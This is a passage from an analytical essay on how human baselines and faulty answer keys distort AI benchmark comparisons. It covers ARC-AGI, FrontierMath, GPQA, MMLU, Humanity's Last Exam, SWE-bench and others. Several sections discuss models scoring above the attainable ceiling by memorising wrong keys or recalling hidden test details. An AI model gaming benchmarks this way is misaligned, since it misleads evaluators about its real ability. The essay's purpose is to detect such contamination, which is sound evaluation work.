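The competition had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI weighted the scores at each difficulty level by that level's share of the full benchmark. This raised the average from 19 to about 30 percent and the pooled score from 35 to 52 percent. These four human baselines all came from one competition, and the highest was nearly three times the lowest.

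Epoch AI could check the adjustment because o4-mini had also taken the full benchmark. The same weighting predicted a score of about 37 percent, but o4-mini scored 19, possibly because the easier problems in the competition were easier than others with the same rating. If the weighting exaggerated the human scores in the same proportion, the average team would score about 15 percent on the full benchmark instead of 30, and the pooled score would be 27 instead of 52. Epoch AI doubted the adjustment because of this discrepancy, but still put the most informative baseline for FrontierMath somewhere between 30 and 50 percent.

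Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, ran a similar study for a new benchmark written mostly by professional mathematicians and students. Five teams of five people worked on 79 problems for about four and a half hours. They could search the internet and use mathematical software but not AI. The researchers published enough detail to compare several statistics:

| | Solved out of 79 | Percent |
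|---|---|---|
| Second-best team | 25 | 31.6 |
| Best team | 30 | 38.0 |
| All five teams pooled | 40 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one attempt | 48 | 60.8 |

Several models beat the best team, but only Gemini 3 Pro beat the pooled score. The choice of baseline therefore affects whether readers would conclude that several models had overtaken strong human solvers or only one had.

Much of the gain from pooling may have come from extra time. Each team had four and a half hours for 79 problems, or less than three and a half minutes per problem. The best team attempted 38 and got 30 right (79 percent of those it tried), and the second-best attempted 44 and got 25 right. If the five teams had divided the problems among themselves, they would have had about 17 minutes for each. Pooling their scores captures only some of that benefit, because the teams didn't plan a division and several may have spent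 time on the same easy problems.

The best team, mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, did better than the team of researchers with PhDs. So did another undergraduate team, which had two olympiad gold medallists. Son and colleagues suggest that the short time limit favoured people trained for contests and that the range of topics reduced the advantage of specialists. They don't think the researchers were worse mathematicians. So "best team" here means best at answering many problems quickly, and a longer test might have had a different winner.

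Pooling also inflates models' scores. On the 340 hardest problems in the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 30.4 percent, but 216 of those problems, or 63.5 percent, were solved by at least one of the models that Son and colleagues evaluated. Calling 63.5 percent "AI performance" and comparing it with one person's score would be misleading, as would comparing a group of people's pooled score with one model's score.

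### Two human scores for ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are sets of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI competitions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

For the first version, ARC-AGI-1, two people attempted the 100 puzzles in the private set. They scored 97 and 98 percent, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that together they solved every puzzle. The often-quoted 98 percent is therefore the better of two individual scores. The pooled score of 100 percent means that each person solved the puzzles the other missed, which suggests that few if any of the puzzles were beyond people like them. But two people who can score this high are probably not typical.

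The second version, ARC-AGI-2, had a much larger study. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 members of the public in San Diego in 90-minute sessions. Participants received between $115 and $150 for coming, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) summarises the results under the heading "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2". This means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the nine or ten who typically tried it, so the 100 percent is not a score like the 98 percent for the first version.

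The same study gives several much lower figures:

| What the figure counts | Percent |
|---|---|
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100 |
| Successful attempts after selection, averaged by puzzle | 75 |
| Successful attempts after selection, by test grid | 66 |
| Successful attempts at all candidate test grids, including rejected ones | 62 |
| Estimated average on the 120 puzzles used to rank models | 53 or lower |

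The last figure comes from a chart of how many people solved each puzzle. On average, about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles, which is 53 percent if nine people tried each one and 48 percent if ten did. The true figure may be lower, because some puzzles have two or more test grids and a person could count toward the minimum by solving only one of them. The 75 percent figure is probably higher because it includes the public training set, where the researchers put the puzzles that most people found easy.

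#### How hard puzzles pass the filter

ARC Prize excluded puzzles that fewer than two people solved. This sounds like a strict test, but some very hard puzzles will pass it by chance. Suppose that only one person in nine can solve a certain puzzle and that nine people try it:

1. The chance that nobody solves it is (8/9)⁹, or 35 percent.
2. The chance that exactly one person solves it is 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or 39 percent.
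3. That leaves a 26 percent chance that at least two people solve it.

So about a quarter of such puzzles would enter the benchmark, and they would look easier than they are. An average of 2.3 people out of nine would have solved each puzzle that passed, for an apparent solve rate of 26 percent when the true rate is 11 percent. A puzzle that half of all people can solve passes 98 percent of the time, so the filter removes many hard puzzles and few easy ones. But the human scores on the puzzles that pass are too high, and a new group of people would probably do a little worse on them.

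#### ARC Prize's defence

ARC Prize claims that people can solve the puzzles, and two solvers are good evidence for that claim. Guessing is hardly a concern, because even a three-by-three grid with ten possible colours can be filled in a billion ways. If two strangers independently produce the correct grid within two attempts, the rule must be possible to find. The participants had no special training, and AI systems are also allowed two attempts.

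The averages may also be too low. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle that someone viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt. Someone with 90 minutes and $5 at stake per puzzle had good reason to skip difficult ones, and each skipped puzzle could count as a failure. The 53 percent figure may therefore reflect how people chose to spend their time as much as what they could solve.

This is a good defence of the claim that all the puzzles are solvable, but it doesn't show that any individual could score 100 percent. The 100 percent is a pooled score from hundreds of people, who attempted an average of 33 test grids each, out of 1,848. The study doesn't report anyone's score on the full set of 120 puzzles.

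The choice of human baseline changes how later models compare with people. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Kimi K3, a model from July 2026, at 60.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is better than the average participant but almost 40 points below the pooled score. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8. All three are far above the average person, but still slightly worse than humans if the human level is taken to be the pooled 100 percent. On ARC-AGI-1, all three scored 98.5 percent, half a point more than the better of its two human testers. They may have failed on the same few puzzles, perhaps because those are ambiguous.

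### ARC-AGI-3 and the median player

The third version, released in 2026, consists of 135 small games. Nobody tells players the rules or even the goal, so they have to experiment. The games have several levels, and the score depends on which levels a player finishes and how many actions they need.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports 486 people and 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. Nobody could play the same game twice.

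A model's score on a level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the number of actions the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25 percent. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels score zero.

At first, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize later changed it to the median player's count. Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 20, 30 and 50 actions, and a model takes 20. The model scores 36 percent against the second-best player and 100 percent against the median player.

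ARC Prize gave luck as the main reason for the change. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and those who chose wrong could no longer finish in the fewest actions, however well they played afterwards. A baseline set by one of the fastest players therefore reflected luck as well as reasoning, as does one set by the best of six students.

At the same time, ARC Prize also raised the cap on each level's score from 100 to 115 percent so that strong levels could make up for a weak one. Under the old cap, players who beat the baseline on nearly every level could still score less than 100 percent for the game, because one weak level lowered their average and extra efficiency on the others did not raise it. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

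#### Which players count toward the median

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes the median only among people who finished the level, so the "median player" is not necessarily in the middle of the whole group. If the number of finishers is even, it uses the slower of the middle two.

In the game r11l, all ten participants finished, so the baseline for the last level is the sixth-fastest player. In bp35, only two of 14 finished, so the "median player" used as the baseline for the last level is the slower of those two. Fewer people finish hard levels, so the baselines for those levels describe a more select group.

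In the published data on the 25 public games, people finished every level in 145 of 342 plays, or 42 percent. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder.

momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, complained that the comparison of "100% human-solvable" with AI scores below 1 percent was "basically p-hacking", because the scoring method guarantees people a high score. The accusation is too strong, since ARC Prize explains its method openly and its data do show that people can finish the games. At least five people finished 16 of the 25 public games. But momom2 is right that 100 percent isn't the average person's score. The AI scores were averages over all the games, including those the model failed to finish, while the human figure leaves out everyone who failed. The average person would score well below 100 percent by the same method, because someone who finishes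 only the first four of five levels can get at most 66.7 percent for that game.

The foundation also excluded participants who quickly abandoned hard games to try more of the easy ones. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this behaviour to a misunderstanding of the payment scheme. The scheme paid $5 for each completed game and nothing for a near miss, so abandoning hard games could equally have been a sensible response to it. Excluding these participants makes sense in a study of what people can do when they try, but it also makes the group look more successful.

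#### GPT-6 Astra's results

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compressed long histories. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort:

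| Reasoning effort | Standard, percent | Provider Adapter, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The same model either fell well short of the human baseline or matched it, depending on how much of its earlier thinking it could keep. The Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions people had, since a person doesn't forget their reasoning after every move, but the Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models.

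ARC Prize also tried a third setup, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize warns against comparing these results directly with the human results, because the human participants could not run code and had no scratch pad.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96 percent of levels, and averaged 52 percent fewer per level. With a lead this large, it matters much less whether the baseline is the median or a somewhat faster player. Astra also finished nearly all the games, which most participants did not. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100 percent, which means it matched or beat the baseline's efficiency across the whole benchmark. The human study provides no evidence that an ordinary person could do the same.

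### When the same answers choose the questions and set the baseline

ARC Prize used the same playing sessions to select games and to set the human baseline for them. Other researchers have done the same with ordinary questions. If they keep only the questions that people answered correctly and compute the baseline from those same answers, people will look better than they are. This bias is easier to measure with ordinary questions than with games.

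*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a benchmark of 5,957 elementary science questions with four options each. Online workers wrote 8,140 questions, and five other workers answered each one. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five got it right, which removed 2,183. They then wanted to use the same answers to estimate human accuracy.

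They recognized that keeping only the questions all five workers answered correctly would have made the human score 100 percent, whatever people's real ability. Under the rule they used instead, no question could have a recorded accuracy below 80 percent.

The bias could be large. If the true human accuracy on every proposed question were 80 percent, about 74 percent of the questions would pass the filter, close to the 73 percent that did. On those that passed, 89 percent of the recorded answers would be correct, so the estimate would be nine points too high.

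Mihaylov and colleagues subtracted three points from the recorded accuracy on the 500 test questions and reported 91.7 percent. They chose three points using Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a limit on how far an average of independent measurements is likely to be from the truth. With 2,500 answers, the chance of an overestimate of more than three points is about 1 percent. But the formula covers ordinary sampling error and assumes that the answers did not influence which questions were included. Here, the answers determined which questions were included, and in the example above the resulting bias is three times the correction.

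For more convincing evidence, the researchers also drew 100 random questions from each of the three parts of the benchmark and collected five new answers to each. People got 88.6 percent right on the training questions, 90.2 on the development questions and 91.6 on the test questions. The last figure is almost identical to the corrected score, so the three-point correction was about right, even though the formula didn't justify it. The bias was smaller than in the example, probably because most questions were so easy that nearly everyone got them right, and the filter made little difference to them.

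GPQA is a harder case. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34 percent, even with unrestricted internet access and more than half an hour per question on average.

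Many AI developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. Those experts score 100 percent on Diamond by definition, and the non-experts are bound to do badly, so neither result measures how well people do on the subset. The 65 and 74 percent figures don't measure this either, because they come from the full set of questions.

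An example shows how far the experts' 100 percent could be from a real score. Suppose an expert gets half of the questions right 90 percent of the time and the other half right 40 percent of the time. The average is 65 percent, as in GPQA. Two experts will both be right on 81 percent of the easier questions and 16 percent of the harder ones. If researchers keep only the questions both experts get right, a third expert would score about 82 percent on them on average. This is higher than 65 because agreement between experts selects easier questions, but lower than 100 because some of the agreement was luck. To find the real figure for Diamond, researchers would have to test experts who had no part in choosing its questions.

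## Whether a perfect score is attainable when answer keys contain errors

The argument for a 100 percent ceiling holds only if every item has one correct answer, the answer key contains it, and the grader accepts it. Each of these conditions fails for some items in real benchmarks.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong key. In the question, someone has 14 bags with the same number of cookies in each, and a total of 28 cookies and 86 candies. How many bags of cookies are there? The question contains the answer, 14, but the key has 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

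Other items have several defensible answers. In another of their examples, ten stalls have 20 cows each, and a man divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The solver must find how many cows are in eight of the stalls. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls and 176 if there are twenty.

Sometimes a grader rejects a correct answer even though the key is right. *ASyMOB* (2025) describes a problem whose answer is ½√x. The stored answer has a stray comma between the ½ and the √x, so a program that compares answers exactly rejects the correct one. The news site The Decoder reports a programming task that asked for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

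### The attainable score

The attainable score is what a perfect solver would expect to get on a benchmark with such faults. Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key. Let *a* be the share with *k* equally good answers, only one of which is in the key. The solver gets all the sound items right, which is 1 − *e* − *a* of the total, and loses the point wherever the key is wrong. On the ambiguous items it can only pick one of the good answers and hope, so it matches the key one time in *k*:

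attainable score = 1 − *e* − *a* + *a*/*k*

If the grader rejects every correct answer to an item, the solver loses the whole point, so that item counts toward *e*.

Suppose that 3 percent of keys are wrong and 4 percent of items have two good answers. On a benchmark with 500 items, this gives:

| Type of item | Number | Points a perfect solver expects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 465 | 465 |
| Two good answers | 20 | 10 |
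| Wrong key | 15 | 0 |
| All | 500 | 475 |

The attainable score is 475 out of 500, or 95 percent. A perfect solver could do slightly better by luck, since the 20 ambiguous items are like coin tosses. It would reach 96 percent about one time in 50. It could never score above 97 percent, because that would require giving a wrong answer that matched an error in the key. A model that scored 98 percent would have given at least five wrong answers that happened to match the key.

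A model that scores higher than it would by answering every item correctly may have memorised the key's wrong answers. It may also have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. For example, a careless solver who divides 28 cookies by 14 bags gets 2, the same wrong answer as the key. But a model that is right on almost every other item is unlikely to be careless only where the key is wrong, so a score well above that level is a reason to look for memorisation.

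SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks in which hidden tests check a model's fix to real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. One test required a specific function name that did not appear in the task description.

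GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which release of the software had introduced it. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, the attainable score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

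### What audits have found

MMLU is a widely used four-option test of 57 subjects, including history, law and computer science. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. More than 9 percent of the 5,700 questions were faulty. After adjusting for the subjects' different sizes, the team estimated that 6.49 percent of the whole benchmark was faulty. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had faults. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Gema and colleagues recorded the faults but did not replace MMLU's answers.

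In law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest this may be due to memorisation. That is plausible for logic, but the law questions are faulty partly because they don't state whose law applies, so a model that assumes American law can match the key without having seen it.

#### Mathematics

Two audits of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, found quite different shares of problems that needed correction or removal. Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 problems to several language models and inspected every problem that at least one model missed. They removed 26 problems and corrected the answer to one, or 9 percent in total, although their introduction puts the figure at 5 percent. *KisMATH* (2025) describes a check that compared one model's answers with the key on 1,000 problems. It led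 to 11 corrected answers and 9 removed problems, or 2 percent in total.

The 95 percent intervals are about 6 to 13 percent and 1 to 3 percent, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Vendrow and colleagues used more models, which would expose more faults. They also removed every badly written problem they found, perhaps including some whose intended answer is easy to guess, and a perfect solver would still get those right. If each removed problem had two good answers, the attainable score on GSM8K would be about 95 percent by their count and 98.5 percent by the count in *KisMATH*.

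Apparently no one has systematically audited MATH's answer key. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses MATH to test ways of detecting models' errors, reports that its matching rule misses some mathematically equivalent answers. That is a fault in the study's grader and doesn't show how many answers in MATH's key are wrong.

GPT-5's score of 99.4 percent on 500 MATH problems indirectly limits how many of the answer keys can be wrong. If the model worked out its answers and didn't share the key's mistakes, at most three of the 500 keys are wrong. The 95 percent interval for the error rate across the whole test set would then end at about 1.7 percent, and the attainable score would be above 98 percent. If the model had memorised some of the answers, more of the keys could be wrong.

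Error rates have been higher for harder problems. Epoch AI originally had experts re-review a random sample of FrontierMath's problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The final figure was 42 percent, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of 350. The human teams in Epoch AI's competition worked on problems from the old version, so they may have lost points for correct answers.

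#### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review each question and several models attempt it eight times. Their own reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had bad keys, because some revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The models' results allow a better estimate. Gemini 3 Pro gained about 30 points on the text-only questions whose problem or answer had changed, and about 8 points across all text-only questions. If the other questions contributed nothing to the overall gain, the changed ones made up about 26 percent of the text-only questions. GPT-5.2's gains of 38 and 10 points give the same share. If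 a perfect solver lost the point on every changed question, the highest attainable score on the original text-only questions would be about 74 percent, or lower if any of the uncertain questions were also faulty.

Some of the models' gains may be artificial. Zhai and colleagues found suspect questions partly by looking for disagreement between the models and the key, and the models could also suggest repairs. Both steps could bring the new key closer to the answers models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk, but a good check would be to have other experts answer the repaired questions without seeing either key.

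One of the repairs is also debatable. The question is about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it, and the answer is the rate at which drafts are accepted when both are the same model. The old key gave a rate below 1 because real chips introduce small numerical differences. The new key gives exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has measured the rate on real hardware might prefer the old answer.

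#### GPQA

One of the creators of GPQA, a set of specialist science questions, estimates in a post on an NYU website that up to about a third of the questions collected for it contain mistakes. The estimate is based on how often experts disagreed with the question writer.

The post uses 74 percent, the experts' score after discounting the errors they admitted, as an estimate of the ceiling for the full set. I think the attainable score is probably higher, since an expert may miss a sound question because it is hard and not realise it afterwards. An expert may also agree with a wrong key, which would make the estimate too high, but this error is smaller.

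The post estimates that between 74 and 100 percent of the 198 Diamond questions are objectively correct, and that the share is probably near the top of that range. It also says that a question could qualify without two correct expert answers, if one expert got it right and the other made a clear mistake. This explains how the experts could score below 100 percent on Diamond. The benchmark site LabIndex lists their score as 81.3 percent.

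LabIndex also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8 percent of the Diamond questions, or 16, may be invalid. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3 percent, or about seven misses. If 16 questions are invalid, the model matched the key on at least eight or nine of them.

This could be memorisation, but GPQA's creator offers another explanation. One physics question has a wrong coefficient in a formula, and a physicist could still tell which option the writer meant, because the right option had to satisfy other conditions. The post argues that above the ceiling, models improve mainly by getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes.

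### Puzzles with computed answers

JustLogic should be the best case for a 100 percent target, because a program generates both its puzzles and their answers. Chen and colleagues checked all 7,000 answers with truth tables, which list every combination of true and false for the statements in a puzzle. The puzzle about relics, barking dogs and fertilizers has three statements, so it has eight combinations. Only three of them make all the premises true, and "fertilizers contain phosphorus" is true in each, so the answer must be "true".

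The check is exact, and it matched 6,972 of the 7,000 answers (99.6 percent). It also showed that the premises always prove the intended conclusion, so the 28 mismatches are probably puzzles with the answer "uncertain", in which the program was supposed to pick an unrelated statement.

At the overall error rate, about four of the 1,050 test puzzles would have a wrong answer in the key. A perfect reasoner would therefore score about 99.6 percent, not the 100 percent that Chen and colleagues expect models to reach eventually, as calculators do in arithmetic. A model that scored exactly 100 percent would have made about four logical errors. The shortfall from 100 percent is tiny, and the key is easy to correct because the truth table gives the right answers.

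The truth tables check the logical formulas but not the English sentences that express them, and mistakes can also enter in that translation. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how mathematicians translated theorems from 50 papers into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematicians had reviewed the translations, AI models found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven cases, the original paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed, usually a trivial one. The team fixed all the problems before release.

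### Repairing the key

Defenders of the 100 percent target can accept everything the audits found, because faulty items can be fixed, just as a teacher can correct a misprint in a class test and still mark it out of 100. Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected bad items in samples from 15 benchmarks so that a perfect score would be attainable.

Their results show why this is worth doing. On most of these old benchmarks, faulty keys accounted for more than half of the last few errors, which people had attributed to the keys. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model they tested in early 2025 got everything right. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, "it" gets full of ink, and the solver must choose whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models got this wrong. With a target of 95 percent, people could have overlooked such failures.

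It is hard to know when all of a benchmark's errors have been corrected. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports more invalid questions in GSM8K and in MMLU's high school mathematics, both of which Vendrow and colleagues had already revised. SWE-bench Verified was also a cleaned benchmark, for which three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks and OpenAI had kept 500 that were supposed to be sound.

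After giving up on it, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and then audited that as well. Investigating agents judged 200 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share at about 30 percent and retracts the recommendation. Some of these tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass, which raises the scores of imperfect solvers but doesn't lower the highest attainable score.

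So the reply works in principle, but a claim that 100 percent is attainable needs evidence from an audit. The ReClor paper's statement that its dataset has no ambiguous questions isn't enough. Anyone who repairs a benchmark should also regrade the human answers against the new key, or the old human score and the new model scores will come from different tests.

### Where experts disagree

Correcting an answer key requires someone who knows the right answer. In the MMLU audit, three reviewers of the same formal logic questions agreed perfectly on which were faulty. For questions on human sexuality, their agreement was only 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one MMLU question, about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, two reputable sources give conflicting evidence.

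Humanity's Last Exam shows a similar split. Among the questions that failed the first check, the reviewers could classify nearly all the mathematics answers as right or wrong, but they left about two thirds to three quarters of the answers in engineering, the humanities and social science as uncertain. Some of this uncertainty reflects the reviewers' limits, because Zhai and colleagues chose to repair questions only in mathematics and four scientific fields. A panel of historians might settle many of the history questions.

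Even a very good panel would disagree on some questions, and those questions have no single correct answer to put in the key. Researchers can remove them, which makes 100 percent attainable on a narrower test. A perfect score on the 1,811 certified questions of Humanity's Last Exam, for example, would be no evidence about the other 689. Researchers can also accept every defensible answer. This makes 100 percent attainable too, but if two of four options count as correct, a random guess earns the point half the time.

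For a field like this, it makes more sense to measure how often a model agrees with a panel of experts, and to use how often the experts agree with each other as the target. A target of 100 percent suits only questions whose answers don't depend on who is on the panel.

### Finding bad items from people's answers

Even a small human study can help find wrong keys. Suppose three people independently answer four-option questions, each gets 80 percent right, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If the key to a question is correct, the chance that all three pick the same wrong option is about 0.09 percent. If the key is wrong, the chance that all three pick the true answer, and are marked wrong, is 51 percent. If 3 percent of keys are wrong, a question on which all three give the same answer and are marked wrong has about a 95 percent chance of having a wrong key.

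People's mistakes aren't independent, because good questions often contain traps. Suppose 2 percent of the sound questions have a trap that catches each person 70 percent of the time. The chance that the key is wrong then falls to about 67 percent. So a shared "miss" is a reason to have an expert check the item before changing the key.

The same check would help with the LogiQA questions that all three postgraduates missed. If they chose the same option on most of these, the key may be wrong. If they chose different ones, the questions are more likely to be hard or ambiguous.

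*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) applies the same idea to models. It looks for questions that many models miss with the same wrong answer, or that more models miss than their overall accuracy would predict. The researchers corrected or removed the faulty ones, leaving 1,500 questions. *Fantastic Bugs* uses another signal, which Stanford AI Lab explains in a post. Solvers with higher total scores should be more likely to get any given item right, so if the best solvers miss an item and the weakest get it right, the key may be wrong. This method needs many more solvers than the six who took the MATH test.

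Checking an answer key with models costs less than checking it with people, but if the models have all memorised a wrong answer, they will agree with the key and nobody will inspect the item. People who have never seen the question don't have this problem. If two of them independently arrive at the stored answer, that is also good evidence that it is right, as with the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

This kind of check needs several people to answer each item, so it doesn't work with the cheaper design in which everyone answers different items. Researchers also have to publish each person's answer to each item. Without those answers for the MATH test, nobody else can check whether the two students who scored 18 out of 20 missed the same two problems.
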